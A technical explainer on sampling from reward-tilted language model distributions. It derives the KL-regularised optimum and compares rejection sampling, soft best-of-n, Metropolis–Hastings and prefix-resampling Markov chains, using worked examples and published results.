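# Exact sampling from reward-tilted language model distributions, compared with best-of-n and reinforcement learning

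## The tilted distribution and why people want samples from it

A language model defines a probability distribution over text. A reward-tilted distribution modifies it by raising or lowering the probability of each possible response according to a score. Sampling from the tilted distribution is one way to steer a model towards what people want. Alternatives include best-of-n selection, which draws several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, and reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights until high-scoring responses become more likely. The tilted distribution is the theoretical optimum of the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. It can be defined in one line but is much harder to sample from.

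### Probabilities, rewards and distances

A language model writes a response y to a prompt x one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

π₀(y|x) = π₀(y₁|x) · π₀(y₂|x, y₁) · π₀(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

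Here π₀ is the base model before any optimisation against the reward. Sampling a response from π₀ takes little compute, and so does calculating the probability of a given response under π₀.

A reward r(x,y) is a number that scores a response y to a prompt x. Programmers sometimes build it by hand, for instance by running unit tests on generated code. More often it comes from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons between pairs of responses. The standard assumption behind this training is the Bradley–Terry model, described in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025), in which a person prefers response y to response y′ with probability exp(r(x,y)) / [exp(r(x,y)) + exp(r(x,y′))]. If y's reward is 1 higher than y′'s, this probability is 73%. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change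 the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between rewards.

The proxy reward is the score that a method optimises, and the true reward is the quality people want. Experimenters often use a larger "gold" reward model in place of the true reward, because asking people about every response costs too much. The proxy reward can differ from the true reward partly because annotators disagree. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that annotators in two well-known projects agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time. They also note that reward models are vulnerable to inputs that earn high scores without deserving them.

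The last ingredient is a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of π from π₀ is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, with the average taken over responses from π:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so swapping π and π₀ generally gives a different number.

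### The definition, and what it maximises

The tilted distribution multiplies each base probability by the exponential of the reward:

π_β(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The temperature β sets how much a unit of reward counts, and its inverse λ = 1/β is the tilt strength. The partition function Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible responses y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add to one.

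Tilting can make a rare type of response common. Suppose the base model produces one type of response to a prompt with probability 0.001, and the weight exp(r/β) is 1,000 for that type and 1 for every other response. Then Z = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.999, and the tilted distribution gives the rare type a probability of 1/1.999, or about 0.50.

Reinforcement learning leads to the same formula. Training with a KL penalty looks for the distribution π that maximises expected reward minus a charge for moving away from the base model:

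J(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

Writing the KL term out as an average and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β · E_π[ log( π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)) ) ]

The denominator inside the logarithm equals Z(x)·π_β(y|x), so

J(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π_β)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π = π_β, so the tilted distribution is the unique maximiser. Jiao and colleagues trace this result at least to a 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the same proof underlies variational inference, a standard statistical technique for approximating one distribution by another.

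The rare-response example shows the trade-off. Measured in units of β, the base model scores 0.007 because it almost never produces the rewarded response and has no KL penalty. A model that always returns the rare type has a reward of log 1,000 ≈ 6.91 and an equal KL penalty, so it scores 0. The tilted distribution has an expected reward of about 3.46, a KL penalty of about 2.76, and a score of 0.69, which is log Z.

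The proof allows π to be any distribution, but a neural network with a fixed architecture may be unable to represent π_β. Even if it can, the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

### Changing the temperature

As β goes to infinity, π_β approaches the base model. As β goes to zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward, or, if several tie, is split among them in proportion to their base probabilities. The change between these extremes can be abrupt. The table shows the rare-response example at different tilt strengths, with the rewards held fixed.

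| Tilt strength, relative to the original | Weight of the rare type | Z | Probability of the rare type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| ½ | 31.6 | 1.031 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.999 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 1,001 | 0.999 |

Dropping the KL term has the same effect as taking β to zero. Korbak and colleagues call the result "distribution collapse", where the optimal model produces only the top-scoring text. They stress that without the KL term, even a perfect reward would lead to a model with one answer per prompt. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also calls the KL term a prerequisite for a non-degenerate optimum, but notes that some recent training methods omit it to allow larger changes.

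### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues argue that the tilted distribution is best understood as the result of a Bayesian update. The base model is the prior, which describes how plausible each response is before quality is considered. The factor exp(r/β) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence "this response is good" given the response. Multiplying the two and normalising gives the posterior, π_β.

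A likelihood of this kind cannot exceed 1, so their derivation assumes rewards of zero or less. If the reward has a finite maximum, subtracting that maximum from every reward satisfies this assumption and leaves π_β unchanged. In the rare-response example, the weights 1,000 and 1 become 1 and 0.001, and the posterior is still 0.50.

The Bayesian reading is most natural when the reward is a log-probability. For example, if r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then with β = 1 the tilted distribution is the base model conditioned on inoffensiveness. For the simpler case of a yes/no reward, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) targets the base model restricted to responses that pass, with their relative probabilities unchanged. If the reward model is trained on comparisons, treating its score as a log-likelihood is more of an assumption, because Bradley–Terry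 scores predict which of two responses a person will prefer and don't determine the probability that a single response is good. The Bayesian view also doesn't determine β, and Korbak and colleagues concede that it offers little guidance on such settings.

The tilted distribution is useful in practice because it separates defining the target from drawing samples from it. These can fail independently, since the target may not match what people want, or the samples may not follow the target. A better sampler fixes only the second problem. If the rare response in the example is rare because it is nonsense that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, a perfect sampler will still return it half the time.

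### Reasons for wanting samples

Reinforcement learning also aims at π_β, but Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, give four reasons to sample from it without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a large model is expensive. Many of the strongest models have private weights, so outsiders cannot fine-tune them. A single trained network must handle every prompt, so it sacrifices accuracy on individual prompts for a good average. And training fixes one notion of human preference, whereas a sampler can use a different reward for each user. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field, adds that fine-tuning satisfies hard constraints only on average, while a method that works at generation time can enforce them on each response. It also notes that sampling afresh for every prompt can be slow, and that training is partly a way to do that work once.

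Samples from the full distribution also provide information that a single best answer does not. Someone who draws fifty solutions to a math problem can take a majority vote, or use the spread of answers to see how uncertain the model is.

Faria and Smith put most weight on the fact that fixing β fixes the target, so more computation only brings the samples closer to it. Best-of-n has no such fixed target, because each increase in n pushes the output towards higher proxy reward. When the proxy is flawed, this can cause over-optimisation, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. A fixed target protects against this only if β is chosen sensibly, because at a low enough temperature π_β is itself an over-optimised distribution.

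### Why the model cannot write the sample token by token

The base model generates text easily because it supplies the right probability for each next token. For the tilted distribution no such probabilities are at hand. The correct next-token probability is

π_β(next token | text so far) ∝ π₀(next token | text so far) × (average of exp(r/β) over all base-model completions after that token)

Computing the second factor requires the reward of every response that could still follow, weighted by its base probability. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) writes the same quantity as a ratio of two sums over continuations. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 100 tokens left to write, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ continuations, which is too many to sum over.

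A two-token example shows the effect. Suppose the first token is "a" with probability 0.4 or "b" with probability 0.6, and the second is "c" or "d" with equal probability. The response "ad" has weight 9 and the other three have weight 1. The total weighted probability of responses that begin with "a" is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.0, and for "b" it is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A correct sampler must start with "a" 2.0 / 2.6 = 77% of the time, although the base model does so only 40% of the time. This difference is entirely due to the second token, which the sampler has not yet generated when it chooses the first.

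### The power distribution

One special case needs no reward model. Set the reward to r = β(α−1)·log π₀(y|x), with α > 1. Then exp(r/β) equals π₀(y|x) raised to the power α−1, and the tilted distribution becomes

π_β(y|x) = π₀(y|x)^α / Z(x)

This is the power distribution, which equals the base model at α = 1. As α grows, it shifts probability toward the base model's more likely responses and concentrates on the single most probable one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that finding that response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm finds it efficiently for every model.

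People are interested in this case because of the idea that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates a model on good answers it could already produce. If that is right, sharpening the base distribution directly should give similar gains. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, reported that approximate samples from the power distribution nearly matched a trained model on mathematics problems and beat it on some other tasks. But *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied their method to a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 90 problems from the AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, and the model solved 10.0%, the same as with ordinary sampling. The power distribution also uses the model's confidence as a proxy for correctness. Huang and colleagues found that correct solutions from one small model, Phi3.5-Mini, had noticeably higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones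 on a mathematics benchmark, but that is a tendency in one setting.

Power sampling differs from low-temperature sampling, although people often confuse them. Low-temperature sampling, a common setting, raises each next-token distribution to the power α and renormalises it before drawing the token. Karan and Du show the difference with a two-token example, adapted here. The first token "a" has probability 0.4 and only one possible continuation. The first token "b" has probability 0.6 and three equally likely continuations, so each of its complete responses has probability 0.2. Take α = 2. The power distribution squares the probability of each complete response, then adds the results for responses with the same first token. This gives "a" a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and "b" a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so power sampling starts with "a" 57% of the time. Low-temperature sampling squares the first-token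 probabilities, which gives weights of 0.16 and 0.36. It starts with "a" only 31% of the time, so the most probable complete response becomes less likely than it was under the base model, where it had probability 40%.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, state that the power and low-temperature distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for two-token sequences. The difference is again the look-ahead factor. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, prove that the power distribution's next-token probability is the low-temperature one multiplied by a term for future completions, then renormalised. The two probabilities are equal at the last token because there are no future completions.

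### What "exact" can mean

Researchers attach three different guarantees to samplers for π_β, and the word "exact" can blur them.

The strictest guarantee is that every draw is exact, meaning that the procedure stops after finitely many steps and its output follows π_β exactly. Filtering against a yes/no rule meets this guarantee. It draws responses from the base model, discards those that fail, and returns the first one that passes.

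A weaker guarantee is that a method becomes exact as computation goes to infinity. Metropolis–Hastings, the method Karan and Du use, repeatedly proposes a change to a response and accepts or rejects it by a rule that needs only ratios of probabilities, so the unknown Z cancels. The chain of responses converges to the target if it runs forever. Soft best-of-n draws n base responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). For bounded rewards, Jiao and colleagues prove that its output distribution converges to π_β as n goes to infinity. These theorems don't show how close a run of realistic length comes to the target. Karan and Du warn that the number of steps a chain needs can grow exponentially if the starting point or the proposals are poor, and that long sequences make this worse. The AIME test used ten steps for each of 16 blocks of text.

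The remaining kind is approximation with a known or measured error. Ji and colleagues estimate the look-ahead factor from M sampled completions and prove that the average error in the next-token probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/M, or to 1/M² after a statistical correction. The proof doesn't give the size of the error for a particular prompt. Their practical algorithm adds further error because it considers only the most probable candidate tokens at each step, and it can also add error by cutting the sampled completions short.

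## Sampling from complete, independent drafts

The simplest samplers for π_β draw complete drafts independently from the base model π₀, score each one with r, and use the scores to choose which to return. Rejection sampling, soft best-of-n and Metropolis–Hastings all work this way. They differ in what the user must know about the reward beforehand and in how close the output comes to π_β for a given number of drafts.

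### Rejection sampling

Suppose the user knows r_max, the highest reward that any response to the prompt can earn. Rejection sampling draws a draft y and keeps it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β). Otherwise it discards the draft and draws another. The probability that one attempt produces y and keeps it is

π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · exp(−r_max/β)

The last factor is the same for every response, so the kept drafts follow π_β exactly. Filtering by a yes/no rule is the special case where failing responses have weight zero.

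Each attempt succeeds with probability Z/exp(r_max/β), so the average number of drafts per sample is

w = exp(r_max/β)/Z = max_y π_β(y)/π₀(y)

This is the largest factor by which tilting raises the probability of any response. In the rare-response example, where the base model produces one type of response with probability 0.001 and that type has weight 1,000, w is 1,000/1.999, or about 500. The sampler needs about 500 drafts per sample even though half of its output is the common type, because it keeps only about one in a thousand common drafts.

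The method's weakness is its dependence on r_max. If the user's bound is too high by Δ, the output is still exact, but the expected number of drafts rises by a factor of exp(Δ/β). With β = 0.1, an overestimate of 0.5 means sampling about 148 times as many drafts. If the bound is too low, the sampler keeps every draft whose reward exceeds it, which caps the weight of those drafts and changes the output distribution. If the user assumes a maximum weight of 100 in the example, the rare type makes up 9% of the output instead of 50%. Learned reward models usually have no built-in maximum, so the user has to guess one from the rewards seen so far, and the responses that exceed the guess are the rare, high-reward ones.

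### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n picks one of n drafts with probability proportional to exp(r/β) and needs no such bound. As β goes to zero with n fixed, it becomes ordinary best-of-n.

For finite n the output only approximates π_β. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, derive its exact distribution:

P_n(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · E[1/Ẑ]

Ẑ = (1/n) · [exp(r(y)/β) + exp(r(Y₁)/β) + … + exp(r(Yₙ₋₁)/β)]

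Here Y₁, …, Yₙ₋₁ are the other drafts. If Ẑ always equalled Z, this would be π_β. But Ẑ is an estimate of Z that includes y's own weight, so a response with a very large weight inflates its own denominator. The output therefore contains too few high-reward responses when n is small, and with n = 1 it follows the base model's distribution.

They also bound the remaining error:

KL(π_β‖P_n) ≤ log(1 + CV²/n)

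CV is the coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of exp(r/β) under the base model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. The number of drafts this bound requires to guarantee a KL divergence of at most 0.01 rises steeply as the temperature falls, from 28 at β = 1 to about 3,700 at β = 0.2 and about 550,000 at β = 0.1. If the top reward is also 1, the expected reward falls short of the tilted distribution's by at most a fraction (w−1)/(w−1+n).

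Verdun and colleagues also claimed, incorrectly, that the 1/n rate for the KL divergence cannot be improved. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis—Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, give a counterexample with two equally likely responses, one of which has twice the weight of the other. The target gives the heavier response probability 2/3. Soft best-of-n falls short of this by about 4/(27n), and the KL divergence shrinks as 4/(81n²). Kurennoy and colleagues trace the mistake to a term of order 1/n that the original calculation treated as order 1/n². The upper bounds above still hold, but soft best-of-n converges faster than they indicate on this example.

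### Metropolis–Hastings with fresh drafts

Metropolis–Hastings processes the drafts in sequence. It starts from one draft, y, with reward r. At each step it draws a fresh draft y′, with reward r′, and moves to it with probability

min{1, exp((r′−r)/β)}

The sampler always accepts a draft with a higher reward than its current response y, and it accepts one whose reward is lower by β with probability 37%. If it rejects the draft, it keeps y for another step. When the drafts run out, it returns its current response.

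The acceptance rule comes from a condition called detailed balance. If the current response already follows π_β, then the probability of being at y and moving to y′ should equal the probability of being at y′ and moving to y. The general Metropolis–Hastings rule achieves this by accepting a proposal with probability

min{1, [π_β(y′) · g(y|y′)] / [π_β(y) · g(y′|y)]}

where g(y′|y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y. Here every proposal is a fresh draft, so g(y′|y) = π₀(y′) whatever y is. Substituting the definition of π_β gives

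[π₀(y′)·exp(r′/β)/Z · π₀(y)] / [π₀(y)·exp(r/β)/Z · π₀(y′)] = exp((r′−r)/β)

Z cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The base probabilities cancel too, so the user needs only the text of each draft and its reward. To check the balance, multiply the probability of being at y by the probability of proposing and accepting y′:

π_β(y) · π₀(y′) · min{1, exp((r′−r)/β)} = π₀(y) · π₀(y′) · min{exp(r/β), exp(r′/β)} / Z

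Swapping y and y′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged. A step therefore preserves π_β.

A classical argument from the 1990s bounds how fast the chain approaches π_β from another starting point. From any current response, the probability of moving to y′ is at least π₀(y′)·exp((r′−r_max)/β), which equals π_β(y′)/w. Each step is therefore equivalent to making a perfect draw from π_β with probability 1/w and otherwise making some other move that preserves π_β. The probability of no perfect draw in t steps is (1−1/w)^t, so the total variation distance from π_β is at most this fraction of its starting value. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of responses. If the chain starts from a base-model draft, its distance after M drafts in total is at most (1−1/w)^M.

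Rejection sampling depends on the same w, and its successes occur at the same average rate as the perfect draws in this argument. A rejection sampler stops at a success, but a Metropolis–Hastings user can't tell when a perfect draw has happened. However, the user doesn't have to know r_max and can fix the number of drafts in advance.

The table gives exact results for the rare-response example, where the target probability of the rare type is 0.500.

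| Drafts | Chance that at least one draft is the rare type | Soft best-of-n returns it | Metropolis–Hastings returns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.087 | 0.091 |
| 500 | 0.394 | 0.276 | 0.316 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.368 | 0.433 |
| 2,000 | 0.865 | 0.433 | 0.491 |

With few drafts, both methods fail because the rare type is usually absent from the pool. With more drafts, Metropolis–Hastings is more accurate than soft best-of-n. The gap is much larger in the counterexample with two equally likely responses, where w is only 4/3. After ten drafts in that example, soft best-of-n misses the target probability by about 0.015 and Metropolis–Hastings by less than 0.000001.

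Users can't easily tell from the drafts when the output is far from the target. In the rare-response example, a pool of 100 drafts contains only common responses about 90% of the time. Every reward in such a pool is equal and the chain accepts every proposal, just as it would if the base model were already the target. Kurennoy and colleagues prove a general version of this. For example, suppose the largest possible weight is 1, the average weight is 0.01, the sampler uses 17 drafts, and the user has 50 more drafts for estimating the error. Then any procedure whose upper bound on the total variation error is valid at least 95% of the time must report a bound of 0.33 or more with probability at least 45%, even when the true error is zero.

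### Which method makes better use of the same drafts

The results above for the rare-response example and for two equally likely responses are instances of a general theorem. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that for every number of drafts M, the output distribution of Metropolis–Hastings is at least as close to the target as that of soft best-of-n. They measure closeness by f-divergences, which have the form

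D_f(μ‖π_β) = Σ_y π_β(y) · f(μ(y)/π_β(y))

where μ is the output distribution and f is any convex function with f(1) = 0. Total variation and the KL divergence in both directions are examples. For these measures, Metropolis–Hastings is strictly closer whenever M is at least 2 and the base model differs from the target.

The paper combines several models rather than tilting one model by a reward. Its target is a weighted product of the models' probabilities for a complete response. The drafts come from a decoder that multiplies the models' next-token probabilities and renormalises at each step, and the product of those normalisers takes the place of exp(r/β). The two settings overlap when each model is the same base model tilted by its own reward, with a common β. The product is then the base model tilted by the weighted sum of the rewards. The paper also notes that the proof of this theorem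 doesn't use the token-by-token structure, so the result carries over directly to reward-tilted targets.

The proof begins by rewriting Metropolis–Hastings as a single choice from a pool. Give each draft j an independent random number U_j, uniform between 0 and 1, and return the draft with the smallest value of

U_j / exp(r_j/β)

An induction on the size of the pool shows that this has the same output distribution as running the chain through the drafts one at a time. A user can therefore generate all the drafts in parallel and select one afterwards. Soft best-of-n has a similar form and returns the draft with the smallest value of

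−log(1−U_j) / exp(r_j/β)

When both rules use the same drafts and random numbers, soft best-of-n penalises a draft more heavily for a large U_j, because −log(1−U) grows faster than U. A high-reward draft with a large U_j can therefore win under Metropolis–Hastings but lose under soft best-of-n. Whenever the two rules choose differently, Metropolis–Hastings chooses the draft with the higher reward.

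The proof also has to show that Metropolis–Hastings doesn't overshoot the target, because returning higher-reward responses doesn't necessarily bring a sampler closer to it. For any finite M, the ratio of the Metropolis–Hastings output probability to the target probability never increases as the reward rises, so the method still returns too few high-reward responses relative to π_β. Soft best-of-n makes the same error to a greater degree. Since f is convex, this ordering implies the inequality between divergences.

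The theorem doesn't show that Metropolis–Hastings is the best rule in every case. For example, if two equally likely responses have weights ½ and 1, the target probability of the heavier one is 0.667. With two drafts, Metropolis–Hastings returns it with probability 0.625 and soft best-of-n with probability 0.583, while a rule that selects in proportion to the squared weights gets closer, at 0.650. But Kurennoy and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only the weights and beats Metropolis–Hastings in one case must do worse in another. They prove this for total variation, KL and chi-square divergence. They also show that (1−1/w)^M is the smallest worst-case total variation error that any rule for choosing among M independent drafts can guarantee when w is the largest ratio allowed, even if the rule can use complete information about both distributions.

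The comparison also assumes that the user fixes M before looking at the drafts. Stopping early based on the drafts seen so far can leave the output farther from the target than a single unselected draft.

### Experiments on small and full-sized problems

Nobody can compute the sampler's output distribution for real responses, so Kurennoy and colleagues first tested the methods on problems small enough to enumerate. They combined three artificial models over a vocabulary of four tokens, with responses of 3 to 10 tokens. The models' next-token probabilities were random, and a concentration parameter controlled how peaked they were. The table shows the mean KL divergence of the Metropolis–Hastings output from the target, over 20 random sets of models in each setting (10 for the longest responses).

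| Setting | Length in tokens | 1 draft | 2 drafts | 4 drafts | 9 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 0.042 | 0.0024 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Flat probabilities | 6 | 0.034 | 0.0017 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Base setting | 6 | 0.154 | 0.022 | 0.0018 | below 0.0001 |
| Peaked probabilities | 6 | 0.603 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.0089 |
| Long | 10 | 0.270 | 0.060 | 0.011 | 0.0008 |

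The second draft alone removed between 70% and 95% of the initial divergence. With nine drafts, Metropolis–Hastings had a lower mean divergence in every setting than the counterpart of soft best-of-n for combined models. In the short, flat and base settings, nine drafts with Metropolis–Hastings beat 51 drafts with resampling. Convergence was slowest when the models' probabilities were peaked, because the decoder and the target then differed most.

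A separate comparison, run with the compute needed for nine drafts, included methods that resample or exchange partial responses. Metropolis–Hastings had a lower estimated error than resampling on all 23 problems, and the lowest of all the methods on 17. On one base-setting problem, always returning the draft with the largest weight gave a total variation error of 0.472, compared with 0.238 for a single unselected draft, 0.030 for resampling and about 0.001 for Metropolis–Hastings. Choosing the top draft concentrates the output on responses with large weights instead of sampling them in the right proportions.

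The advantage of Metropolis–Hastings over resampling becomes very small with trained models. One experiment combined two fine-tuned versions of Gemma-4-E2B-it, a small Google model, one trained for accuracy and the other for brevity. It used 50 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and enumerated continuations of up to four tokens, with eight candidate tokens at each step. Halfway through a response, with equal weight on the two models, a single draft had a mean divergence of 0.0013. Two drafts removed 96.8% of this with Metropolis–Hastings and 76.0% with resampling. With nine drafts, the mean difference between the methods was at most 0.00017 across all conditions tested. At the start of the response, a single question accounted for about 98% of the mean difference in two of the three weightings.

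On complete GSM8K responses, the two methods were practically indistinguishable. With equal weights and 17 drafts, both raised accuracy from 88.9% to 90.2%. A majority vote over the same drafts reached 91.3%, but that method isn't designed to sample from the target. On conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, again with 17 drafts and equal weights, Metropolis–Hastings lowered the average combined reward from 0.379 to 0.368. This is compatible with the theory, because moving closer to the target improves expected reward minus a KL penalty, even if the reward alone falls. The models in this test also only approximated tilted distributions. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer Metropolis–Hastings when both methods have the same drafts, but these experiments give no sign that the choice affects users much.

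Generating the drafts uses the most compute. In the GSM8K tests, producing three drafts in parallel on one GPU raised the average waiting time by 16–20% but roughly tripled the number of generated tokens.

### How many drafts are enough

A widely used rule estimates how many drafts are needed from the KL divergence between the target and the base model. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that about exp(KL(target‖proposal)) samples are necessary and sufficient for accurate estimation "in a fairly general setting". Importance sampling reweights draws from one distribution, the proposal, to represent another, the target. Soft best-of-n is a version of it that returns one of the draws.

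In the rare-response example, KL(π_β‖π₀) ≈ 2.76, so the rule suggests about 16 drafts. Yet the chance that 16 drafts contain the rare type at all is only 1.6%. Written out as an average log-ratio, the KL divergence is

0.50 × log 500 + 0.50 × log 0.50 ≈ 3.11 − 0.35 = 2.76

Taking logarithms turns a 500-fold ratio into 6.2, and averaging then lowers it further by including the common half of the target, which is easy to sample. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) similarly notes that, for rare events, averaging the logarithm of the weights reduces the influence of the rare, large ones. Averaging the ratio itself instead gives one plus the chi-square divergence, and *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives necessary and sufficient sample sizes in terms of this quantity. In the example it is about 250, much closer to w ≈ 500.

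The full theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis does allow for this problem. As *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) states it, if n = exp(KL + t), the average relative error of the estimate is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2·√P(log-ratio > KL + t/2)

where the probability is over responses from the target. In the example, half the target has a log-ratio of 6.2, far above the average. The second term therefore stays at 1.41, which makes the bound useless, until n reaches about 15,800. The rule of thumb works when log-ratios cluster around their average, and here they don't.

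Any method that returns one of M independent drafts returns y with probability at most M·π₀(y), because the probability that y appears among the drafts is no higher than that. With 16 drafts, it returns the rare type at most 1.6% of the time. Whatever the selection rule, it needs at least 500 drafts to reach the target's 50%.

For long responses, the KL divergence can become the right guide to how many drafts are needed. The critical-budget theorem of Kurennoy and colleagues applies to a sequence of problems in which the log-ratio, over responses from the target, has a centre d and a spread s that grows without limit. If the number of drafts M satisfies log M ≈ d + b·s for a fixed b, the smallest achievable total variation error approaches the share of the target whose log-ratio is more than b spreads above the centre. No rule for choosing among M independent drafts can do better, even with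 full knowledge of the target, because responses above this cutoff are too unlikely to appear among the drafts. Metropolis–Hastings and soft best-of-n both attain this limit.

If a log-ratio is the sum of many independent contributions, its centre is the KL divergence. This grows in proportion to length, while the spread of the log-ratio grows only as the square root of length. The required log M is then close to the KL divergence, so M grows exponentially with length. Kurennoy and colleagues illustrate this by repeating a two-token problem in which the decoder starts one branch with probability 5/8 when the target probability is 1/2. Each repetition adds only 0.032 to the KL divergence, but 500 repetitions, or 1,000 tokens, bring it to 16.1. At that length, the limiting formula gives an error of about one half with 10 million drafts, and reducing the error to about 0.02 takes roughly 900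 billion drafts.

A reward tilt doesn't always make w grow exponentially with length. The log-ratio of any response is at most (r_max − r_min)/β, where r_min is the lowest possible reward. If the reward is one score between 0 and 1 for the whole response and β = 0.2, then w is at most e⁵ ≈ 148 at any length. The exponential growth appears when the total reward accumulates over tokens and β stays fixed. The power distribution is one example because its reward is proportional to a sum of token log-probabilities. Verdun and colleagues reached the same conclusion for a simplified model with independent tokens and additive rewards. They based their claim that the growth is unavoidable partly on the lower bound that turned out to be false, but the critical-budget theorem supports the claim independently.

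This much computation is needed only because the sampler must choose among complete drafts. The target in the repeated two-token problem is simply uniform over all responses. A sampler that computes the look-ahead factor for each token can draw from it exactly, using a number of model evaluations proportional to the response's length.

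## Markov chains that rewrite the end of a response

Samplers that choose among complete drafts discard even the good parts of a rejected draft. A Markov chain can instead keep part of its current response and redraw the rest. Because a language model generates text from left to right, the beginning is the easiest part to keep. In *QUEST*, Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) built such a sampler for machine translation. Faria and Smith adapted it to reward models trained on human preferences and called the result QAlign.

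### One step of the chain

The base model writes a complete response y to start the chain. Each step then works as follows.

1. The sampler picks a position i uniformly from the |y| tokens of the current response.
2. It keeps the tokens before i, and the base model writes a new ending. Together they form the proposal y′, which has |y′| tokens.
3. The reward model scores y′, and the chain moves to it with probability

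min{1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) · |y|/|y′|}

If the chain doesn't move, y counts again as the next sample.

This probability comes from the general Metropolis–Hastings rule, which multiplies a ratio of target probabilities by a ratio of proposal probabilities. Write s for the beginning that both responses share, e for the old ending and e′ for the new one. The ratio of target probabilities is

π_β(y′)/π_β(y) = exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) · π₀(e′|s)/π₀(e|s)

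Z and π₀(s) have cancelled. To propose y′ from y, the sampler must pick position i out of |y| and the base model must write e′. To propose y from y′, the sampler must pick the same position out of |y′| and the base model must write e. The ratio of proposal probabilities, return over forward, is therefore

[π₀(e|s)/|y′|] / [π₀(e′|s)/|y|] = (|y|/|y′|) · π₀(e|s)/π₀(e′|s)

When the two ratios are multiplied, the probabilities of the endings cancel, which leaves only the reward term and the length ratio.

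Suppose the current response has 120 tokens and a reward of 2.0, and β = 0.5. The sampler picks position 81 and keeps the first 80 tokens. The base model writes 70 new tokens, so the proposal has 150 tokens, and its reward is 1.8. The reward term is exp(−0.2/0.5) = 0.67 and the length ratio is 120/150 = 0.80, so the chain accepts the proposal with probability 0.67 × 0.80 = 0.54. If the proposal's reward had been 2.2, this product would have been 1.19 and the chain would have accepted the proposal with certainty.

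The length ratio corrects for any particular cut being less likely in a longer response. Without it, the chain would converge to a distribution proportional to |y|·π_β(y), which favours long responses.

Because the base probabilities cancel, the user needs only the rewards and lengths of the two responses. Faria and Smith point out that the method could therefore work with a private model through an API, although they tested it only on models with public weights. The API must let the user supply the start of a response for the model to continue. The base probabilities cancel only if the model that writes the endings is the same as the π₀ in the target, at the same temperature. If they differ, the user needs token probabilities from both.

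Most of the translation experiments by Faria and colleagues used a different target, proportional to exp(r/β) without the base model's probability. The acceptance rule then still includes the endings' probabilities, and only the reward makes gibberish unlikely under the target. In a small comparison on English and Russian, the two targets gave similar translation quality, and the one without the base model's probability gave slightly more varied output.

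### How β sets the acceptance rate

The acceptance rate depends on how much rewards vary relative to β. If the rewards of base-model responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the chain redraws the whole response at every step, then in the long run it accepts 48% of proposals when β = σ, 16% when β = σ/2 and 0.5% when β = σ/4. Proposals that keep the beginning of the current response usually differ less from it in reward, so the chain accepts more of them at the same β.

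Faria and Smith tuned β on 128 samples from the GSM8K training data until the chain accepted about half of its proposals. This gave β = 1 for a reward model they trained on mathematics and β = 0.5 for a general-purpose one. They write that this fairly high acceptance rate ensures the chain mixes well.

People often tune Markov chains to reach a chosen acceptance rate, but they normally adjust the proposals and leave the target alone. Here β is part of the target, so choosing it to make sampling easier also changes how strongly the reward counts. In the bell-curve example with complete redrafts, an acceptance rate of 50% corresponds to β ≈ 1.05σ. At that setting, the tilted distribution's average reward is 0.95σ above the base model's, between the averages of best-of-3 and best-of-4. Rewriting only endings allows a smaller β, and so a stronger tilt, at the same acceptance rate. Faria and Smith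 also kept the general-purpose model's β for benchmarks other than GSM8K, although rewards on those benchmarks may have a different spread.

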